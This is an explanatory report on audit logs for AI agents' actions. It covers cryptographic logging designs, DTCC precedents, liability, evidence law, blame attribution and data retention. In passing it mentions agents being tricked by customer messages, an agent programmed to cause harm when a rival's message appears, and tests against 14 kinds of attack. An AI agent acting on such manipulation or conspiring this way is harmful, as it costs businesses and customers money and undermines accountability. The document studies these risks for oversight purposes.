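In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation keeps its own log and vouches for its own agents. Two organisations exchange only the public keys they need to check each other's signatures. When the shop's agent contacts the payment company, the payment company's software checks who is calling, whether the caller's model, tools and instructions match an approved set, and whether the request is allowed. The software then records each allowed action in the payment company's signed log, with the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details.

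Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and tested 14 kinds of attack, most within a single organisation and the rest involving a second. With all the checks on, the share of attack attempts that failed rose from 43% to 84%, although the researchers inferred some of the results instead of measuring them. Normal tasks succeeded 91% of the time without the checks and 92% with them. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, including about 24 to write the log entry. The attack results are evidence for checking requests but not for keeping separate logs, since all eight organisations wrote to one shared log. The log entries did not yet record which agent had delegated a task to which.

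Kühlewind and Birkholz concentrate on that missing link. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each party records its own actions and passes on two codes, one identifying the whole task and one identifying the previous step. An auditor can use the codes to put the records together and find the step where the request for a cheap flight turned into a business-class booking.

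Their design has four types of record, covering conversations with the user, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Services record the requests that reach them, not what the agent reports having sent. An independent auditing service signs the records and enters them in a tamper-evident log, or in several logs if the parties don't trust any single one. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design won't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

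The proposal is at an early stage and has no published tests. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and a new version of the draft proposal appeared in September.

Separate logs suit companies that won't hand their data to a common operator. If the shop and the payment company also recorded each other's latest root in their own logs every hour, neither could rewrite an old entry without contradicting the other's log. But an investigator would have to collect records from every company, and records would be missing if a company had lost its log or gone out of business.

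### A public ledger as an anchor

The Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain as its witness. Each entry covers eight matters, including the action the model proposed, the rules the software applied, any human approval, what the software actually ran and what changed as a result. After every 100 entries, for example, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and combines its root with the previous result:

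Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the new tree, and Rₜ is a 32-byte code that the recorder publishes on the blockchain with a reference to the previous code. The company keeps the entries themselves.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries in ten places. The table shows how often each version of their system noticed.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain |
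|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The only changes the hash chain missed were to the last entry. These results confirm that the software works as designed, which isn't surprising, since it was built to detect these attacks. The workload was mostly artificial but also included 38 events from real coding agents.

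Recording an entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The cost of publishing depends mainly on the choice of blockchain and how often the recorder publishes to it. The figures below are for 100,000 entries at one per second. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

| Entries per published code | Time between codes | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on top of it |
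|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The interval matters because an attacker who takes over the company's computer can rewrite entries that no published code covers yet. A small shop with 50 refunds a day would need two days to fill a batch of 100, so it would do better to publish at fixed times. A shared operator could cover all its members with one code a minute, which would cost about $3.30 a day at the cheaper network's assumed prices, however many entries the members made.

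Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compare, only a public blockchain works without the parties agreeing in advance on whom to trust. That is true only of the published codes. The parties still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and someone has to keep the entries and hand them over, because a 32-byte code can't restore a lost log. The researchers did not test rival methods such as witnesses or timestamping services, and they accept that those may be cheaper and simpler for parties that can agree on an auditor.

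### Choosing an arrangement

| | Central store | Separate logs | Public ledger as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Audita | Agent Trust Infrastructure; Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft | Agent Flight Recorder |
| Who holds the entries | One operator | Each organisation | Usually the organisation that runs the agent |
| Who could expose a second version | Everyone who holds the root | The other organisations, if they compare roots | Anyone with the entries and access to the ledger |
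| Main weakness | Depends on one operator | Someone has to collect and connect the records | Protects a log but does not preserve it |

These arrangements can be combined. For refunds and purchases, a practical design might have each firm keep its own full log and send a central operator only the fields that can be matched, with a few outside witnesses signing the operator's roots. The contract between members of a shared log would already name the operator, so it could also name the witnesses. A public ledger would help more where the parties have no contract, such as when an agent sends a message to a stranger's website.

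A valid proof shows that an entry has not changed since the operator logged it, but none of these designs makes a record authoritative in the way the warehouse's records are. For the entry to override the shop's and the payment company's own copies, the two must have an agreement that it does.

### The plan to put the warehouse on a distributed ledger

Financial firms have already tried to replace central record-keepers with distributed ledgers, in which several organisations' computers hold synchronised copies of one record. In 2017 DTCC planned to move the warehouse to a distributed ledger. DTCC would govern the network and IBM would manage it, according to FIA (2017), a trade association for the futures industry. David Rutter, who ran the ledger company R3, said at the time that shared records would free back-office staff from reconciliation.

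DTCC and its partners took 18 months to rewrite the warehouse's software, and 15 large banks were testing it by November 2018, according to DTCC (2018). DTCC expected to finish testing in early 2019 and launch the system afterwards. The new warehouse opened in October 2022, more than three years late, and ran on ordinary cloud computing. The ledger remained only as an optional way to connect. WatersTechnology's *Cloud trumps blockchain* reported that no client appeared to be using it.

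The most likely explanation is that the banks didn't need the ledger. They already trusted DTCC's copy and could check it against their own. The ledger would not have removed DTCC's role, because the 2021 terms describe ledgers "maintained by or for the Company". A bank that connected through the ledger would have had to install and maintain new software to get the same record.

### The Australian exchange's abandoned replacement

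In December 2017 ASX, the main Australian stock exchange, announced a larger change. It would replace CHESS, the system that settles Australian share trades and records who owns the shares, with one that the firm Digital Asset would build on a distributed ledger. The project was repeatedly delayed, and a review by the consultancy Accenture found serious problems with the design. ASX halted the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. A year later it chose a conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services.

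Large conventional software projects fail too, so the failure doesn't prove that distributed ledgers can't work. But ASX would have run the new system, just as it ran the old one, so its users would have taken on the risk of an unfamiliar technology without gaining independence from the operator. Companies that plan a shared log for agents could avoid this by starting with an ordinary database and adding signed roots and witnesses, which need far less new software.

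### DTCC's tokenization service

DTCC returned to ledgers in late October 2026, when it launched a service for shares and bonds. DTCC (2026) describes its products as "tokenized representations of DTC-custodied securities". DTC, The Depository Trust Company, is the DTCC subsidiary that holds most US securities. A token is a blockchain entry that its holder can transfer, and here it represents a security that DTC continues to hold.

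These tokens were first traded on 15 July (Asset Servicing Times, *DTCC completes US trades using tokenised assets*). At launch, 19 firms had signed up for the service (Jakubowski, 2026, *DTCC launches tokenisation service with 19 firms signed up*). It runs on the Canton Network, which serves financial firms, and on a private blockchain that uses the Besu software (Thompson, 2026, *DTCC Launches Tokenization Pilot Across Canton and Besu*). By early December, DTCC was considering adding functions (Basar, 2026, *DTCC Tokenization Service Considers Adding Functionality*).

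Tokenization creates two records of who holds a security, one on the blockchain and one at DTC, so there must be a rule for which one prevails. DTC described its design to the SEC in 2025, before SEC staff cleared the service. When a bank asks for tokens, DTC moves the bank's shares into a pooled account and issues tokens to the bank's approved blockchain address. The bank can then send the tokens directly to another approved address. A DTC program called LedgerScan tracks these transfers and updates a database outside the blockchain, and that database is DTC's official record of who holds the tokens.

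Under that design, DTC holds the authoritative copy, although the transfers start on the blockchain. DTC can also reverse a mistaken transfer or replace tokens if a firm loses its key. The details may have changed before the launch, but DTCC describes the tokens as representations of securities in its custody, which fits this design.

A shared log of agents' actions could divide the work similarly. The shop and the payment company could exchange signed receipts directly, over a blockchain or any other network, while their contract named the operator's database as the copy that prevails. They would then need a rule for when the database missed a receipt or recorded it wrongly. DTC can correct its records because it holds the securities, but the operator of an agent log would not hold the shop's or the customer's money.

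## Liability and the weight of the record in a dispute

If an agent refunds $4,200 instead of $420, the operator of a shared log can preserve evidence of the mistake but can't get the money back. Unless the customer returns the extra $3,780, one of the companies involved has to bear the loss. Swap traders settled many such questions in advance when they accepted DTCC's terms, and the members of a shared log could do the same among themselves. (The application of those terms to agents, and the analysis of incentives at the end, are original reasoning.)

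### What the warehouse's terms require

DTCC published the terms on 24 December 2020 in notice TIW732, and they took effect on 1 January 2021. The warehouse's rules have since moved to another DTCC subsidiary, so the liability terms may have changed.

Under the presumption described earlier, a user cannot deny that it authorised a record sent through its own access. Each user is also responsible for preventing unauthorised access by its own staff or outsiders.

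The presumption would settle less in an agent log, because the furniture shop could accept that it submitted an entry but deny that it authorised the refund. The members would have to decide whether to extend the presumption to cover actions as well as entries. If they did, every request made with the shop's refund key would count as the shop's own, even if a customer's message had tricked the agent or a thief had copied the key.

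There is a good argument for extending it, because the shop chooses the agent, writes its instructions and guards the key, while the payment company sees only a valid request. But a conclusive presumption would leave the payment company with little reason to query a refund ten times the usual size. It might be better to treat requests as authorised if they fall within a limit the shop has signed, and to make the payment company responsible for anything it pays above that limit.

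The terms also include a promise that only "authorized personnel" acting within their employment will use the system. An AI agent is not an employee, so on a literal reading, a bank that let an agent submit trades would break this promise but still be bound by every record the agent sent. A contract for an agent log would have to state that agents may act for members.

Users may not object to a record in court solely because it is electronic or because of how the system stores it, but they can still claim that it is based on a mistake. Under similar terms, the shop couldn't ask a court to ignore the log of the $4,200 refund on those grounds, but it could argue that the amount was a mistake. That argument would mainly help the shop against the customer, since courts generally let people recover money they paid by mistake. However, a customer who has spent the money in good faith may have a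 defence. The argument would be less useful against the payment company, which paid what the shop's software requested.

DTCC takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the data users submit. If its simple negligence causes a loss, it owes a user no more than the highest fees that user paid in any one month of the past year. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but even then DTCC does not pay for indirect losses. Users must cover DTCC's costs if someone breaks in through their connection, except to the extent that DTCC was at fault.

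Suppose the members of an agent log adopted all these terms, extended the presumption to actions, and the shop never paid more than $300 a month in fees:

| Cause of the mistake | Who bears the $3,780 at first | Whom they could try to recover it from |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote $4,200 | The shop | The customer, or the model developer if its contract allows |
| The customer tricked the agent | The shop | The customer |
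| A thief used the shop's key | The shop | The thief |
| The payment company misread $420 as $4,200 | The payment company | The customer |
| The operator carelessly lost the entry that showed a request for $420 | Whichever firm can't prove its version | The operator, but only up to $300 if the shop bears the loss |

The shop bears the loss in the first three cases, although it may have had no way to prevent the model's error. Whether it can recover anything from the developer depends on a contract that the developer probably wrote. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks.

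An agent log would also need a clause letting each user enforce the log's procedures directly against other users. The warehouse's terms included such a clause until the end of 2020, but DTCC removed it, so it is less clear how one user could now rely on the authorisation rule against another. In an agent log, the payment company would need that right because the operator would have no money at stake and little reason to sue the shop.

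### Why the contract cannot bind an outsider

Suppose the agent tries to recover the $3,780 but charges it to a stranger's card. The shop and the payment company both log the charge, and their entries match. Their contract can settle between them that the charge took place, but it can't establish that the stranger owed the money, because the stranger never agreed to the contract.

In court, the matching entries would simply be evidence. They might be strong evidence of the amount and time, since two firms recorded these separately. They would be weaker evidence on any point where both firms benefit from the same answer, such as whether the stranger consented to the charge.

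The shop's terms of sale could ask its own customers to accept the log as final, but consumer law limits the effect of such a clause. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term may be unfair if it unduly restricts the evidence available to a consumer. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a provider's record of someone using a card or password does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. Only businesses can agree to give up that second protection.

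The members' contract would still matter to the stranger indirectly. If it required the payment company to repay outsiders immediately and recover the money from the responsible member later, the stranger would not have to wait for the firms to resolve their dispute.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of October 2024 will determine what evidence a company has to produce in claims by some injured outsiders. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under a directive from 1985.

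The directive would not help with the mistaken refund or the stranger's card. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for injuries, damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses.

A better example is a family whose AI agent, while tidying their computer, permanently deletes ten years of photographs. If they sue the maker of the agent software, the case could proceed as follows:

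1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as proof that the agent was running when the photographs disappeared.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and protects any trade secrets.
3. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.
4. The family still has to prove its loss. It also has to prove that the defect caused the loss, but the court presumes this if the defect would typically cause that kind of damage.
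5. The maker can rebut either presumption with evidence of its own.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the maker has, so on its own it could reward companies for recording less. Two other provisions reduce the problem. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The court also presumes a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks logging functions required by law.

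A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit this liability to an injured person. The members of a shared log could therefore agree on which of them ultimately pays, but their agreement couldn't reduce what the family receives.

The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, so a company that only deploys an agent will usually face claims under national contract or negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive with disclosure duties and presumptions for negligence claims, including claims against users of high-risk AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

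### Electronic ledgers in EU law

A law can stop everyone from objecting to electronic records, not only the parties to a contract. Since May 2024, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services has barred courts from rejecting an electronic ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic. The regulation defines a ledger broadly, as a sequence of electronic records that preserves their integrity and their order in time, so both a blockchain and an ordinary database with the right protections can qualify.

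A "qualified" ledger has a stronger status because courts presume that its records are intact and in the correct order. To qualify, a ledger must be run by one or more qualified trust service providers approved by a national authority. It must also establish where each record came from, keep the records in a unique order and make any later change immediately detectable. The hash chains and Merkle trees described earlier could meet the last requirement.

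The presumption applies to outsiders too. If the stranger claimed that the shop had altered the log after the charge, they would need evidence. But the presumption does not cover whether an entry was true when someone made it, so a qualified ledger has much less force than a "Certain" record in the warehouse.

### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

US federal courts already have ways to admit computer records. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can show that a record is genuine by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying.

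*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay that examines federal court opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the possible abolition of the first of these rules. One criticism is that the rule confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. However, an October 2025 memo to the federal committee on evidence rules warned that abolition could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence". An entry showing that a payment company received a request for $4,200 is this kind of evidence.

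The committee has been more concerned about conclusions that AI systems reach. If an expert witness relies on AI, the expert has to show that the method is reliable. But someone who only ran the AI might present its answer without understanding how the AI works. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the reliability standards for experts to such evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment on the rule ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

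Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a redraft that covers only AI. The redraft would require advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. But the committee recommended no action for now, and the body that oversees it agreed in June.

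The rule's future is doubtful. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference on the redraft that autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the redraft became law, it probably wouldn't prevent a party from using an agent's log. The shop would offer the entry to show that the model wrote $4,200, not that $4,200 was the right amount, and that requires no expert opinion. The redraft could apply to a program that read the logs and concluded that the developer was to blame, because a person who drew that conclusion in court would normally have to qualify as an expert.

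According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that evidence law still has no rule that squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A shop manager could similarly tell a court that the agent had admitted to misreading the order. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence, so a court should prefer the log of what the agent received and sent.

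### The Australian recommendation

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on 24 November 2026. Recommendation 22 concerns agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible. According to Neely's summary of it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026), the law must be able to hold those people or companies accountable. The report contains more than 40 recommendations, and none is law yet, according to Dynamic Business's *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

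Neely, who advises companies on technology, concludes that businesses need good records because the agent will never be the defendant. He recommends them for agents that spend money, make commitments for the business or advise customers, but thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings. He cites a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent was allowed to make refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, but software outside the model stopped a $40 one.

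Some courts and tribunals already reason similarly. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The recommendation leaves open how to divide responsibility among several companies. The customer can reasonably hold the shop accountable for a wrong refund, but the shop may think the model developer or software maker should share the cost.

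### How Audita divides responsibility

Audita, the central recording system that Du and Chen published in August 2026, also includes a method for dividing responsibility. After an incident, the software uses the links and intended effects listed in the signed messages to work through these steps:

1. It sets aside any message whose intended effect never contributed to the harm.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages, or of missing messages such as a required order to stop, that would have prevented the harm if they had been different.
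3. It gives each set a grade.
4. It reruns the incident with the change to confirm that the harm would not have occurred.
5. It compares each party's own messages with duties that the parties registered in advance.

The grade is:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the set, and |W| is the number of other facts that the software must hold fixed to reveal the set's effect. A party gets the highest grade of any set that contains one of its messages. If one message alone made the difference, the grade is 1. If either of two messages alone would have caused the harm, only changing both would have prevented it, so each gets ½.

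Suppose the shop had added a second program, a checker, with a duty to block refunds over $500. The table applies the method to the shop, an example Du and Chen do not use.

| What happened | Causal grades | Findings on duties |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested $4,200 against its instructions, and the checker did nothing | Agent 1, checker 1 | Both broke a duty and are culpable |
| Two agents each ordered the closure of an account without permission, and either order would have been enough | ½ each | Both broke a duty and are culpable |
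| The agent also requested a second refund of $4,200, which never reached the payment company | Second request 0 | The second request broke a duty but caused no loss |
| A relay program passed on the request unchanged, as its rules required | Relay 1 | The relay was involved but is not culpable |

The grades are not shares of the $3,780 bill. In the first row they add up to 2 because either program could have prevented the loss on its own. Du and Chen describe the results as an input to courts, insurers and regulators, who still have to divide the bill.

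### What Audita guarantees

The guarantees depend on the earlier assumptions about recorded messages and signing keys, and on exact reruns of the software. Du and Chen prove that, under those conditions, Audita never finds a party culpable if its own messages complied with its registered duties.

This protects parties even against a conspiracy that uses genuine signatures. A dishonest firm could program its agent to cause harm whenever a message from a particular rival appeared. The rival's message would then be a real cause of the harm, since the harm would not have happened without it. Audita would report the rival as involved but not culpable, and would identify the firm that programmed the agent to respond this way.

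Deleting evidence does not clear anyone either. If messages are missing, Audita reports a range of possible grades instead of a single grade. A culprit with a true grade of 1 might lower the bottom of the range to 0 by deleting messages, but the top would remain 1, and the report would list the missing messages and their authors.

A further proof shows that when rule-following agents can make honest mistakes, no test based only on the record can clear every agent that followed the rules and also catch every wrong output that caused harm. If the refund agent followed all its registered rules but misread $420 as $4,200, Audita would find nobody culpable. The money would still be missing, so the members' contract would have to specify who pays when nobody broke a rule.

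### How well it performed in tests

In one set of tests, Du and Chen had a team of AI models solve maths problems, introduced faults, and compared Audita with an AI judge that read the log and named a culprit. In another, they simulated accidents using patterns from 42 public records of robot accidents. The error in the table is the total difference between the reported and correct grades, so 0 is perfect.

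| Test | Audita | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Maths team, average error | 0.16–0.17 | 0.59 |
| Five types of simulated accident, average error | 0 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Accidents that were nobody's fault: how often it blamed someone | 0% | 100% |
| 184 existing logs from another benchmark: how often it named the right agent | 41% | 41–51% |

The first two results partly reflect the researchers' choice to define the correct answer using the same theory of causes and duties that Audita uses. The third is more striking because the judges could have answered that nobody was responsible, but they blamed someone every time.

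The maths tests also show why blaming one model is often inadequate. In 138 of 145 failures, a model that made an error shared responsibility with another that had a duty to combine the answers correctly.

The last row is probably the best guide to a dispute over a commercial agent. The logs in that row could not be rerun, so Audita lost its main advantage and did no better than the judges. The shop would have a similar problem if it used a developer's hosted model, because it could rerun the model only approximately.

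When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on a signed log. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not blame anyone wrongly.

When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties that set the standard of conduct, 69.8% of the findings on culpability flipped. The shop, the developer and the payment company would therefore argue about the list of duties before they joined, because it could determine who pays in most later disputes.

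### When it pays to keep a log

A complete log can clear a company or prove it was at fault. Having no log can also lose a case, if the court presumes the worst. Suppose a claim is worth *D*, the company would turn out to be at fault with probability *p*, and keeping the log costs *c* for each claim. Without a log, the company loses with probability *q*. If a log always reveals the truth, keeping one is cheaper when:

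pD + c < qD

For a $10,000 claim with a 30% chance of fault and a logging cost of $200, the expected cost with a log is $3,200.

| Chance of losing without a log | Expected cost without a log | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because the injured person has to prove everything | $1,000 | No log |
| 50% | $5,000 | Log |
| 90%, because the court presumes fault | $9,000 | Log |

In this example, a company that thinks only about lawsuits would keep a log once its chance of losing without one rose above 32%, which is why rules on missing evidence matter so much. The calculation leaves out other reasons to keep logs, such as fixing faults and satisfying insurers.

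The temptation is stronger after an incident. A company that learns it was at fault can expect to pay the full $10,000 if the log survives, so losing the log would save it money unless it faced a penalty for doing so or was certain to lose the case anyway. US federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party had a duty to preserve the data and intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, would normally avoid that penalty.

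### Whether an agreed record helps

An agreed record would give firms more reason to log facts that two parties can see. Suppose that, under the members' contract, an entry submitted by only one firm became the agreed version after five days unless the other firm objected. A shop that kept no log would then have to accept the payment company's figure or contest it without evidence. Both firms would also have to submit their entries before they knew whether anyone would complain, which would make it harder to leave out damaging ones.

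The effect could be the opposite for facts that only one party knows. Suppose the spending limit had blocked nine requests for excessive amounts from the refund agent in the past month. If the shop sent these attempts to a shared log, the victim of a tenth error could use them to argue that the shop knew about the problem. Without them, the error would look like an isolated accident. The shop's lawyers might therefore advise it to submit only the fields that the contract requires.

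A binding record could also make firms careless about their own logs. If nobody could reopen a matched amount, the shop would gain little from keeping separate evidence of it. The warehouse's terms avoid this by still letting a firm claim that there was a mistake, which the firm needs its own evidence to prove.

An agreed record would probably improve the logging of payments, times and request codes, but not of instructions, approvals and failed attempts, unless the contract also penalised parties for omitting these. The contract could list what each party must submit and have software send it automatically. If a party left something out, the others could presume the version of that fact least favourable to that party, which could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its server had crashed.

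Audita's ranges suggest a way to apply this. If evidence is deleted, the contract could use the upper end of the resulting range, because deletion never brings that end below the culprit's original grade. If the contract used the lower end, a culprit could save money by deleting evidence. But the upper-end rule should apply only to messages that the culprit itself was responsible for storing. Otherwise the payment company could increase the shop's bill by deleting the shop's messages.

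## Who owns the data and who may see it

A company that keeps something out of a shared log may be hiding a mistake, but it may also be protecting a customer's privacy or a trade secret. Swap traders settled who may see their data in the same terms that govern liability. (The comparisons with agents are original reasoning, except where they come from a named source.)

### What the warehouse keeps confidential

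Section 8 of those terms sets out what DTCC may do with trade data but does not specify who owns it. DTCC must keep confidential the details of each trade, any reports or payment amounts it produces from them, and the name of any company that a user settles through. This duty continues after a user leaves.

| Reader | What the reader may see |
|---|---|
| The bank and the fund | Their own trades, which they may share within their corporate groups |
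| A user's contractors | What they need for their work, once they sign a non-disclosure agreement that DTCC accepts |
| Matching services and DTCC's affiliates | What they need to run their services |
| Regulators | Market totals and the positions of individual firms without their names |
| Courts and regulators with an order or request | Any information DTCC considers necessary or appropriate to comply, including names |
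| The public and data buyers | Totals and averages that identify no user |

The terms give DTCC more freedom to disclose data than its users have. If a court demands records from the fund, the fund may disclose only what the law requires. DTCC may hand over confidential data even if an authority only requests it, and is not liable to the fund for doing so. If the fund asks DTCC to release a trade record to someone else, DTCC can require the bank's consent first, because the record also describes the bank's business.

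DTCC may publish or sell data, such as the warehouse's total of 1,872 contracts on Oracle, mentioned earlier. The terms forbid totals for groups that might expose a user, such as groups based on size or market share, and require published categories to contain enough firms. If only two insurers used the warehouse and DTCC published their combined position of $900 million, an insurer with $500 million could subtract its own figure and learn that its competitor had $400 million.

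This arrangement works mainly because the bank and the fund already know everything in their shared record, so the terms only need to restrict everyone else's access. It also helps that the data describes firms and includes little about private individuals.

### What an agent's log exposes

An agent's log contains a lot of information that only one party knows. In the armchair example, the agent refunded $4,200 instead of $420. Suppose the customer had written that she was in hospital when the chair arrived, so a neighbour signed for it.

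| Part of the log | Who already has it | Who might object to sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time and request code | Shop, model developer and payment company | Hardly anyone |
| The customer's message | Customer, shop and model developer | The customer and the neighbour |
| The shop's instructions, including its refund limit and the discount it offers angry customers | Shop and model developer | The shop |
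| The model's full reasoning | Model developer | The model developer |
| The payment company's fraud score for the refund | Payment company | The payment company |

Each objection is reasonable. A fraudster who learned of the $500 limit could claim $499 every time. Some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text. The payment company doesn't want anyone to learn how to get a low fraud score. The neighbour has no contract with any of the companies and may not know the log exists.

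Only the first row resembles a swap record. Three parties already hold its fields, so a shared log could include them without revealing anything new to any of the three. They are also the fields the operator can match. A log limited to them would avoid most of the confidentiality problem, but it would omit the instructions and messages that might explain the extra zero.

Secrecy can also harm the people in the log. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and found few documented systems that reliably allow this. They group users and "data subjects", the people the data describes, together as the source of an agent's authority. In the armchair example these are two people. The customer asked for the refund and has an email about it, but the neighbour could object only after learning that the log contained their name.

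Access becomes even harder when an agent hands a task to other agents. Surapani and colleagues note that a sub-agent may have its own hidden instructions and its own memory. If the shop's agent passed the refund to an agent run by a returns company, the shop might not be able to read the instructions that led to the mistake.

### What model developers keep

Model developers' business terms generally leave ownership of outputs with the customer. In 2025, business customers owned the model's outputs under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, and Google Cloud's terms disclaimed ownership of new material its models generated. Under such terms, the shop owns the output containing the $4,200 request. But ownership doesn't entitle the shop to search the developer's systems or ensure that the developer still has a copy.

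OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out how long the company keeps data from each service:

| Service | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for individuals | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days |
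| API, through which other companies' software uses the model | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| API with zero data retention | Never logged |

OpenAI may keep the data longer if the law requires it, except under zero data retention, when it has no stored data to keep. A lawyer for the company still described a 30-day period to a court in May 2026.

Agents mostly use models through an API, so the last two rows matter most for a shared log. Card networks typically give customers around 120 days to dispute a charge. If a customer disputed a charge on day 60, the developer would already have deleted its copy of the model's output, and if the shop used zero retention, the developer would never have kept one. Zero retention keeps a break-in at the developer from exposing the customer's hospital stay, but it also means there is no second copy to check the shop's record against.

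The developer could send a hash of each output to the shared log before deleting the text. It would probably need the shop's permission, because a developer usually handles a business customer's personal data only on that customer's instructions. The members' contract would therefore have to override, or at least add to, each shop's existing contract with its developer.

### Erasure and permanent logs

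Tamper-evident logs are meant to keep every entry, but European law sometimes requires a company to delete one. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

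The shop could therefore keep the amount and date of the refund for its tax records. It would have a much weaker case for keeping the customer's remark about the hospital for ten years, especially since health data has extra protection.

Deleting the message from a hash chain or a Merkle tree would look like tampering, so the usual solution is to store the message outside the log and put only its hash inside. The shop can then delete the message after a valid request, and the log still verifies because the hash remains.

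A plain hash may give away what it is supposed to hide. Suppose someone knows the format of a refund entry and the customer's card, but not the order number or the amount. With 10,000 possible orders and a million possible amounts, there are 10 billion combinations. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the shop's software can add a long random number, called a salt, to the entry before hashing it:

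h = H(entry, salt)

Guessing an entry from its hash is hopeless without the salt, so the hash is practically useless to anyone once the shop deletes both the entry and the salt.

Whether the law treats such a hash as personal data depends partly on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's top court ruled that coded data may be personal for a company that can link it to someone, but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to do so. The salted hash might therefore be personal data for the shop, which has the original, but not for the operator. European data protection regulators were more cautious in draft guidelines from April 2025, which advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles.

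### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can also stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it had reproduced their articles, although nearly all the people in those logs had nothing to do with the dispute.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered data from individual and Team users of ChatGPT and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers or data under zero retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments and appealed.

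The obligation ended on 26 September, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the users were.

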